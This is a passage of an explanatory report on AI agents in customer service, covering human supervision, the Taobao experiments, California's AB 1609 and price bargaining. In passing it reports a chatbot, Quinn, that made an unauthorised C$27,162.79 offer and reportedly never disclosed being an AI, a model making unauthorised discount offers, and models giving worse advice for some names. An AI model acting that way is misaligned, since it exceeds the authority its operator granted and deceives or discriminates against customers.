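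A confirmation screen works for bookings because the passenger and the airline both want the right flight, so the passenger has good reason to correct a wrong date. It wouldn't have protected BMW Toronto, because Giacomelli would have pressed "yes" if Quinn had asked him to confirm that he would receive C$27,162.79.

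## What human supervision adds and what it costs

An employee could have stopped Quinn's offer of C$27,162.79 by reading it before it went out. BMW Toronto's salesperson called moments later, but the customer already had the figure in writing. So the timing of human supervision matters. An employee can approve each of an agent's actions, watch its conversations and step in when something goes wrong, or receive only the conversations that the agent passes on.

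### Approving, watching and receiving

An employee who approves each action can stop a wrong refund or a foolish promise if she checks it properly. This arrangement is the safest but also the slowest, because the customer has to wait for her every time. Customers face similar delays when human staff need someone else's approval. On Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, support workers in early 2024 took about 36 seconds to identify a customer's problem, but the average chat lasted nearly eight minutes. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative AI in Action* that workers have to get approval from sellers or back-office systems for the solutions they propose.

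If the employee only watches, the agent can answer immediately. But she usually reads a message after the customer has, and she will miss some when she has several chats open. Alarms can direct her attention, but only to problems someone anticipated.

When an agent hands over only the cases it flags as too hard and the customers who ask for a person, the employee who takes them never sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Those customers may also have to queue. But each employee can cover more conversations. T-Tech's system, which hands over cases when its confidence is low, cut operators' time per customer by 39%, so each operator could serve about 63% more people.

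| Arrangement | What the employee can catch | Customer's wait | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Any mistake she notices, before it takes effect | At every approval | Alibaba's AI drafts shortened chats by 1.1% |
| Watches and steps in | Mistakes that she or an alarm notices, often after the customer has seen them | Little until she takes over | About three chats at once on Taobao, as before |
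| Receives what the agent passes on | Only cases that the agent or the customer flags | Possibly a queue after the handover | About 63% more customers per operator at T-Tech |

These figures come from different tasks, so they are only a rough guide. The two from Alibaba come from the experiments described below.

### The Taobao experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment from August 2024 that is probably the best evidence on having workers watch an AI agent and step in. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 Taobao support workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 kept answering every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats from the two weeks before the agent went live and the 17 days after. Alibaba considered fewer than 10% of chats standard enough for the agent (5.8% in this sample), and the supervising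 workers handled the rest alone.

The agent identified the customer's problem, asked questions and followed the company's standard procedures. Two alarms, one for customer frustration and one for requests the agent couldn't handle, each transferred the chat to the worker, who could also take over unprompted. In an example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 yuan and got only 598 back. The agent said there was no problem with the refund. After the handover, the worker found that the customer's refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

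Among chats considered fit for the agent, chat duration fell by 16.8% compared with the control group, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, though this increase could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

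The supervising workers' other chats were 1.8% shorter and rated 0.09 points higher, apparently because the workers switched away from them less often. These chats made up 94% of the total, so the small gain offset the large drop in ratings for the agent's chats, and the average rating over all chats didn't change significantly. But if the agent handled half of all chats and the effects stayed the same, the average rating would fall by about 0.16 points.

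Workers had about three chats open at a time, whether or not they supervised the agent. But Alibaba hadn't changed how it distributed chats, so the experiment doesn't show how many chats a full-time supervisor could watch.

### Which chats people could rescue

Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that control workers had handled alone.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
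|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Alarm for a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alarm for a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

The paper's duration figures are changes in the logarithm of the duration. Log changes are close to percentage changes only when they are small, so the 64.6% fall is actually about 48% and the 40.8% rise is about 50%.

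Workers dealt well with technical cases, where the request was beyond the agent's ability. These chats took longer than if a worker had handled them from the start, but customers rated them about the same. Workers did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. After taking over, they sent these customers 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 in the technical cases, and were less active in asking questions and proposing solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because they thought these customers were hard to win back.

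That may be right, but a difference of one message is small, and a worker who arrives late in a chat may have less left to ask. Pay could also have contributed. The paper's description suggests that ratings affected workers' earnings only for chats that weren't fit for the agent, so a bad rating on one of the agent's chats may not have lowered their pay.

Frustrated customers accounted for fewer than 9% of the agent's chats, too few to explain most of the fall in ratings. If we weight each change in the table by its share of chats, roughly two-thirds of the fall came from chats the agent finished alone. Customers in those chats didn't come back with the same problem any more often than usual, yet they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues think the reason is probably how the agent communicated. Better interventions by workers wouldn't have helped here, since no alarm went off and no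 worker saw a reason to step in.

The comparison between types of chat is also weaker than the main experiment, because Alibaba randomised the workers and not what happened in each chat. The customers in the third row are there because they became frustrated. Their matches in the control group had similar histories and opening messages, but many may have stayed calm. The 0.93-point drop therefore probably overstates the harm the agent did.

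The evidence for stepping in early has the same weakness. Workers who took over unprompted usually did so earlier than those prompted by the frustration alarm, and their ratings fell much less. But they chose which chats to enter and may have picked the ones they could save. Customers are still plausibly easier to help before they become furious. Alibaba could test this by making the alarm more sensitive in a random half of the chats.

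The models are also old. Alibaba built the agent in May 2024, and tau-bench scores have risen so much since then that an agent built today would probably need a person in far fewer than 65% of its chats. It's less clear that the ratings would recover, because they fell sharply in chats where the agent hadn't obviously failed.

### When AI drafts and a person sends

Alibaba had tried a more cautious arrangement on Taobao from 23 January to 19 February 2024. It randomly selected 2,895 of 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job and gave them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat. The suggestions went only to the worker, who could send them to the customer with one click, edit them or ignore them. This is fairly close to having a person approve each action, though the workers wrote the rest of the chat themselves.

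The experiment covered about 2.56 million chats. Workers with the assistant identified problems 8.2% faster and their ratings rose by 0.04 points, while repeat contacts within three days didn't change. The effects are small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points.

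Ratings rose slightly when the AI assisted a human employee, and fell clearly when customers dealt with the AI agent directly. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the assistant helped with after-sales problems in general and the agent handled only standard requests. But both come from the same marketplace in the same year. The company still needs nearly all of its staff when it uses the assistant, however, because the assistant shortened the average chat by less than six seconds.

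Neither experiment changed what the company was willing to give customers. Ni and colleagues note that Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer stayed the same, so the assistant could help a worker explain a refund but not grant one outside the rules.

The assistant also seems to have made the best workers worse. Access to it raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings, but lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. The best workers spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly, so Ni and colleagues think the suggestions disrupted their routines. These effects are surprisingly large, given that the best workers used the assistant in only 18% of their chats. Workers tend to do worse after an unusually good month, with or without AI. Comparing the best workers with equally good ones in the control group should remove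 that effect, and Ni and colleagues say random assignment allows this comparison. Even so, managers should probably wait for a second study before taking the assistant away from their best staff.

### Why supervision helps less in a negotiation

Neither experiment involved bargaining, so any lessons for bargaining are inferences. Suppose the motorcycle dealer's AI agent offers the $1,000 motorcycle for $830 to a customer who would have paid up to $950, and a salesperson then takes over. He might have sold it to her for $900, but she has now seen $830 in writing, so he can realistically only go down from there. He could try to withdraw the offer, as BMW Toronto did, but he would run the same risk of a dispute. A worker who takes over a muddled refund has an easier job, because he can still pay the right amount and the customer will usually be glad of the correction.

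Alarms like Taobao's wouldn't go off either, because a customer who gets too low a price is delighted and the agent has no difficulty with her request. The dealer could add an alarm for low prices, but $830 is above the $800 minimum and might be the right price for another customer.

Having the salesperson approve every offer would prevent the mistake. But if the agent makes five offers, the salesperson has to read the chat and think about the price five times, and he might as well write the messages himself. The dealer could instead have him take over as soon as the customer asks for a lower price, before the agent has named one. Devin Daly of Impel described roughly this arrangement at car dealerships, where the assistant tells the salesperson that price matters to the customer. To an outsider, this looks the same as banning the agent from bargaining.

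### California's right to reach a person

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 1609 will require large companies to let customers ask for a person at any point in a chat. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally, and customers whose account address is in California. That would include big airlines, insurers and retailers, but usually not a single car dealership.

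During business hours, a customer must be able to request a person with a simple command or menu choice. The company must make a good-faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. A company that only offered appointments would apparently comply. Once she has reached an employee, the company must try not to keep her waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The 15-minute limit on connecting her doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Companies without telephone service don't have to start one if customers can reach a person promptly in another way.

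The law also forbids these companies to present a chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the company must clearly disclose that the customer is dealing with a bot. An earlier Californian law, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), already banned using bots to deceive people in order to sell them something, but only if whoever used the bot intended to mislead. The new duty applies regardless of intent. Any company large enough to fall under the law would take a risk by using a chatbot like Quinn, which reportedly never identified itself as AI.

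Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* warns that customers may still be able to sue under the state's unfair-competition law. Credit-reporting agencies are exempt, as are hospitals when they communicate about health care.

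### The arguments over the law

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union with many members in customer service, sponsored the bill. Its vice president, Frank Arce, argued that human support is more effective, more efficient and better for privacy, in a statement included in *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, published by the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur. Zbur, who wrote the bill, said that people who need to refill a prescription or sort out a bill deserve to reach someone who can help. The union has an obvious interest in protecting jobs, and the shorter chats on Taobao count against its claim about efficiency, though the low ratings there support its complaint about quality. The Judiciary Committee was already sympathetic, since its analysis introduces AI chatbots with the remark that "everybody hates them".

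Banks, insurers and technology companies opposed California's AB 1609. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA AB 1609* (2026) argued that time limits would rush employees and make it harder to prioritize emergencies or suspected fraud. The coalition's earlier letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), gave the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's pension. An employee who rushes the checks might send the money to a fraudster.

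The coalition also feared that companies would always have to employ enough staff for their busiest hour. This objection was much stronger against the early drafts, which limited waiting to five minutes at a time and ten in total. If 6,000 customers of a streaming service asked for a person in the hour after a price rise, and each conversation took ten minutes, the company would need about 800 employees to reach everyone within 15 minutes. It would need about 100 if it spread the appointments over a ten-hour day.

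Legislators accepted some of the coalition's other requests, such as an exemption for power and telecoms outages. But they didn't limit the duty to cases where the chatbot had already failed, or restrict penalties to repeated or wilful violations.

The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) raised a different problem with an early draft of the bill. The draft didn't require companies to record their response times, so the attorney general would have had to prove violations from customers' complaints alone. The final law doesn't require such records either. The foundation would have preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or by software.

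PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for AI conversations that a human finishes. This makes handovers cheaper for businesses that use the software, but it also gives Zendesk a reason to design products that avoid handovers.

### Spain, the EU and what a person may concede

Spain's customer-service law of December 2025, Law 10/2025, is stricter about waiting times. It lets customers of large companies ask for a person and sets a target of answering 95% of such calls within three minutes on average. The law gave companies a year to adapt, until the end of December 2026, a few days before California's law takes effect.

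EU law gives consumers no general right to reach a person in customer service. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required that people who interact directly with an AI system be told that it is one, unless this is obvious. Since 19 June 2026, a separate directive on financial services sold at a distance has let consumers ask for a person when a company uses chatbots or similar tools to explain a contract. Article 22, the data-protection rule described earlier, covers significant automated decisions, not ordinary conversations.

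A right to reach a person could give customers a second chance to bargain. The motorcycle customer could get the AI agent down to $830, then ask for a human and bargain again from there. But the Californian law doesn't require that the person have authority to lower the price. It defines a customer service agent as a human being who provides service or support, and the coalition complained that an earlier draft didn't specify whether the employee had to be able to solve the problem. A company could presumably comply by connecting the customer with somebody who repeats the AI agent's last offer.

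## Customer trust and fair prices

Customers' reluctance to accept a price from a machine may not explain why companies leave bargaining to staff. Surveys show that many people are wary of AI agents, but people say they are wary of agents that make bookings too, and companies use those anyway. Fewer experiments have tested actual offers, and some suggest that people react surprisingly calmly to a bad price from a machine.

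### What customers say

In March 2026 the pollster YouGov surveyed more than 5,700 adults in the United States, Britain and India for Expedia Group, which owns several large travel-booking sites. Of those surveyed, 53% were comfortable letting AI suggest travel options. But 66% wouldn't trust an AI assistant to buy or book anything for them, and 68% preferred booking with a trusted travel brand to using AI chatbots and agents.

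As Expedia words it, the comparison behind the 68% is rather lopsided, because only one of the two options includes the word "trusted". It also seems to be about general-purpose AI, since *The AI Trust Gap*, a commentary by Expedia's head of AI, Amatriain, gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. An airline's own agent belongs to a travel brand, so a passenger could agree with the 68% and still be happy to let that agent change her flight. Expedia would also lose business if travellers booked through ChatGPT instead.

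Even taken at face value, these answers poorly explain what companies do. If distrust decided which tasks companies give to software, airlines would keep bookings for their staff, since two-thirds of travellers say they don't want AI to book anything. Expedia's published results include nothing about haggling.

Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in 2025. According to its *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), most people who had used AI for customer service saw some benefit, but nearly one in five saw none, a bad result compared with other uses of AI. Half of all respondents worried that AI would keep them from reaching a person. Only 29% trusted organisations to use AI responsibly, according to Qualtrics' *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report*.

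A later survey asked 7,001 consumers about their most recent contact with customer service, which should be more reliable than asking about AI in general. In Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026), AI agents scored 4.41 for friendliness and 4.08 for understanding the problem. Qualtrics makes a lot of the second figure, but the average for all channels was only 4.16. Whether the company solved the problem mattered far more. Customers gave an average of 4.44 for understanding when it did and 2.78 when it didn't. (Some of that gap is probably just annoyed customers marking everything down.)

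### Bain's argument about refusals

The survey results give little evidence of how customers react when an agent turns them down, which a haggling agent would have to do constantly. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) argues that customers stop accepting AI agents at this point. If a bank employee declines to reverse a fee, the customer asks for a supervisor, who may also decline, and eventually the customer drops the matter. But most people turned down by a bot, Bain writes, will insist on speaking to a human, "if only to have someone to argue with".

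This is plausible, and it would be a good reason to keep a bot out of price negotiations. But Bain asks readers to imagine the bank customer and doesn't report how many real customers behaved this way. Its data concern something broader. American bank and telecoms customers gave simple digital tasks, such as ordering cheques, average scores of 40 to 50, while scores for complex problems were sometimes near or below zero. (Bain describes the scale as running from 0 to 100, which can't be right if some scores were negative. Net promoter scores, which its product is named after, run from −100 to 100.)

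Those scores cover tasks on apps and websites, so they aren't ratings of bots specifically. Someone disputing a fraudulent charge is also likely to be unhappier than someone ordering cheques, whoever handles the case. To test its claim, Bain would need to have bots and employees give the same refusal to similar customers and count how many in each group escalated.

Bain also expects the problem to fade, perhaps over many years, as customers learn that a human won't give them a better answer. But if a company lets its employees make concessions and doesn't let the bot, customers would learn that a human can give them a better answer.

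### What customers do

A survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026) shows that willingness to use a chatbot can far exceed actual use. In their latest service contact, 49% would have been open to using a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used one. The gap is partly due to companies not offering chatbots. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, though this is also a prediction about their own behaviour. In results from the same survey that Gartner (2026) published a month earlier, 87% called access to a human essential, yet 58% of those who use generative AI had already let it complete a task for them.

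The best-known experiment on actual purchases, *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed that it was a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

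When customers were told they were talking to a bot, they were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was no less competent. Telling them later in the call reduced the damage. Companies in the EU can no longer wait, because the AI Act requires disclosure from the first interaction.

That result is strong evidence about unwanted sales calls from scripted bots in the 2010s, but weaker evidence about chats that customers start themselves. A stranger's call is easy to cut short, and people have little reason to be polite once they learn the caller is a machine. The customers also had much less experience with AI than people have now, and Luo and colleagues found that such experience reduced the effect.

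A much larger trial found no such penalty. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Twenty of the sites, mostly selling furniture and holiday accommodation, already had staff answering chats, so Tannenbaum could compare Javo with them. Javo's greeting said that it was an AI. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Satisfaction was also nearly the same, at 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for staff. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

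These numbers are less impressive than they would be from an independent researcher, because Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo. He states that nobody independent reviewed the statistics and that he didn't register the study in advance. Many of the sites came through his network of clients. The paper also has a small inconsistency, in that its plan counts Javo as no worse than people if its sales fall short by less than 10%, while its results use a margin of 7%. Javo meets both margins, since the plausible range runs from 5% worse to 6% better.

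The trial has no group that met an undisclosed Javo, so it can't show whether disclosure reduced sales. Visitors who dislike bots could also leave the chat closed. Tannenbaum also cites Fang and colleagues (2025), who found that an AI chatbot raised sales by 16.3% on a large retail platform compared with offering no service. People do seem willing to buy from AI at a posted price, but neither result means that they like the agent as much as a person in every setting. As described earlier, Taobao's customers gave its agent clearly lower ratings.

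Javo was trained not to offer discounts outside a site's policy, and a filter checked every price before the visitor saw it. In an audited sample, Javo made no unauthorised offers, while a general-purpose model behind the same filter made three.

### Klarna's return to human service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the usual example of a company that trusted AI too much. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time employees. It said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff and came back with the same problem 25% less often. The assistant's tasks included handling refunds, returns and payment problems.

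In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again, and he said customers should always be able to reach a human. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement that customers were equally satisfied. Klarna hadn't published the underlying ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether quality fell later or the early average hid a group of badly served customers.

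Klarna kept the assistant running and took no tasks away from it, although news coverage treated the change as a U-turn. In November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, more than in 2024, and had saved $60 million. The human service is closer to an addition, and Siemiatkowski has likened it to a VIP offering. Klarna's experience is therefore a good argument for letting customers reach a person, but it provides almost no evidence about haggling, which Klarna never described as one of the assistant's jobs.

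### Do people take a worse price from a machine?

*Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) found that when an offer was worse than people expected, they were more likely to buy, and more satisfied, if it came from an AI rather than a person. They responded better to a human when the offer was better than expected. The first result is the opposite of what we would expect if customers resented prices from machines.

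The researchers' explanation is that people don't think a machine has intentions. Suppose a ride home costs three times as much as the ride into town. People see a human who quotes that price as greedy, but they assume a machine only calculated it. They also don't give a machine credit for a generous offer, because they don't think it meant to be kind. Making the AI more humanlike strengthened the impression that it had intentions, so people gave it more credit for good offers.

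Garvey said in the University of Kentucky's *AI Bot vs Live Agent* that the research began with a suspicion that people have a "blind spot" when they negotiate with AI, and accept offers they would refuse from a human. If that's right, it counts against the idea that companies leave bargaining to human staff because customers distrust machines, since a dealer who cared only about margins would want a machine to deliver the high price.

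It also suggests another reason to have staff, rather than an AI, make some concessions. The hotel in the earlier example gives up to €50 to a guest woken by drilling because it wants her to feel well treated and come back. If she gives less credit for the same €50 when it comes from an AI, the hotel gets less for its money. This reason applies more to goodwill payments than to haggling, where the dealer mainly wants a good price.

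Bain says people won't take bad news from a bot, while Garvey and colleagues say they take it better from one. The two appear to contradict each other but may be describing different situations. A customer can accept or decline an expensive ride, but a customer disputing a fee thinks the company owes him money, and he can often ask for a person. The experiments by Garvey and colleagues deserve more weight because Bain's claim rests on an imagined case. But the experiments predate ChatGPT, and the offers in them didn't come from an AI that could argue back.

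In a closer test at the University of Osaka in March 2026, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, 2026) had 78 people repeatedly divide 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. One player proposes a split. If the other refuses, they swap roles and try again, but each refusal makes the points worth less. After one refusal, the first player's points are worth 60% of their original value and the second player's 40%.

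GPT-5.4 nearly always opened by offering the other player 40 points. The human could not gain financially by refusing, because even all 100 points in the next round would be worth only 40. People still refused 14.0% of GPT-5.4's offers below 50, so some of them gave up money to punish a machine. They refused such offers from other people about as often (14.7%).

Fu and colleagues found neither the extra tolerance that Garvey and colleagues reported nor any extra hostility. But their experiment was small and could have missed a difference of about nine percentage points in either direction. The paper also reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected bad offers from AI more often than those from humans. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many people preferred a human opponent even when it cost them money. The extra tolerance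 may therefore exist only in some settings, such as shopping, where customers are used to software setting the price.

A third group in Osaka knew that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they could infer that the AI's points might go to another participant. They accepted 97.6% of the low offers. This matters for companies because a sales agent always bargains on someone's behalf. Buyers on Xianyu might bargain less hard with a bot if they remember that a private seller gets the money, but customers probably wouldn't feel the same sympathy for a car dealership.

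People also offered the AI slightly less than they offered each other, an average of 38.2 points compared with 41.7. Applied to the $150 at stake in the motorcycle sale, that difference would be a small loss of about $5 for a dealer who lets an agent haggle.

### Different prices for the same motorcycle

Even if customers don't mind dealing with a machine, they may mind that haggling makes people pay different prices for the same thing. Suppose the motorcycle dealer sells three identical motorcycles for $830, $870 and $930. The customer who paid $930 may have been in a hurry or may hate haggling. With a posted price, all three customers would have paid the same.

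Varying the price can let a buyer who can't afford more than $820 get a motorcycle that would be out of reach at a posted price of $870. But haggling doesn't reliably help people with little money, because it favors those who are persistent and know what to say. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Jin (2024) in which people pushed back less in their counteroffers to an algorithm than to a human, because they assumed the algorithm was better informed. The effect was especially strong among participants from poorer backgrounds, who might pay more as a result.

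Customers who send their own assistants to bargain would also face unequal prices. In the simulated sales that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more, which would add about $17 to an $870 motorcycle. Customers with weaker agents might never notice the difference, just as users of the weaker model in Anthropic's staff marketplace did not.

Shoppers can get angry about different prices even when nobody haggles and the differences are random. In December 2025, Instacart stopped tests that showed grocery shoppers different prices for the same items at the same time, after Consumer Reports revealed the differences. Instacart said the tests hadn't used personal data. A haggling agent would regularly produce such differences, and customers could compare them by posting screenshots.

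A worse possibility is that the price depends on who the customer is. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked language models for advice about named people, such as how much to offer someone for a car. The advice was less favourable for names common among women and racial minorities, and worst for names associated with Black women. The models were advising a user, not negotiating with the person named, but a sales agent could easily show the same bias. Fu and colleagues also cite Sinha and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's opening offers and how it divided the surplus varied with the language of the prompt. A dealer whose agent serves customers in English and Spanish might charge one group more without knowing it.

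Human salespeople can also treat customers unfairly. In a 1995 study, the economists Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent trained testers to Chicago-area car dealerships to bargain from the same script. Dealers quoted white men lower prices than they quoted women or Black men, and the gap for Black men was about $1,000.

An AI agent is at least much easier to check for bias than a salesman, because the dealer can run the same conversation under a thousand different names overnight. He may choose not to run this test, since the results would be useful to anyone suing him as well as to him. There is also a partial remedy, since Haim and colleagues found that the bias could disappear when the prompt included a relevant number, such as an estimate of the item's value. A system like FishBargain goes further, because code sets the price from the offers and the seller's minimum without using the buyer's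 name.

### The law on individual prices

Charging people more because of their race or sex is already illegal in many places, whoever sets the price. Under Britain's Equality Act, a shop can be liable for direct discrimination even if nobody intended it. A dealer whose AI agent gave worse prices to customers with certain names couldn't use the defence that he never instructed it to.

Other personalised prices are usually legal, but some laws require companies to disclose that a price is personalised. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. A company that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set her price must display this notice next to it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The act exempts insurers. The state's attorney general can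 seek up to $1,000 per violation.

It isn't clear how the act applies to haggling. If the dealer's agent looks up a customer's past purchases and holds out for more because she has always paid the asking price, the dealer surely has to display the notice. If the agent uses only the figures she types into the chat, the dealer could argue that these aren't personal data, but the act defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or device, and a chat under her login might well qualify. A cautious dealer would show the notice every time, which would probably make customers less willing to raise their offers.

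Since May 2022, a similar EU rule has required online sellers to tell consumers before a purchase if the price was personalised automatically. The rule doesn't cover prices that change for everyone, such as an air fare that rises as the plane fills up.

These disclosure rules give companies a reason to leave haggling to staff, however well the software bargains. Neither law requires a salesman to tell a customer that he guessed what she could afford from her shoes and set his price accordingly, but a company would have to notify her if its software did the same with her purchase history. An airline's AI agent can charge every passenger the same €40 change fee without such a notice.
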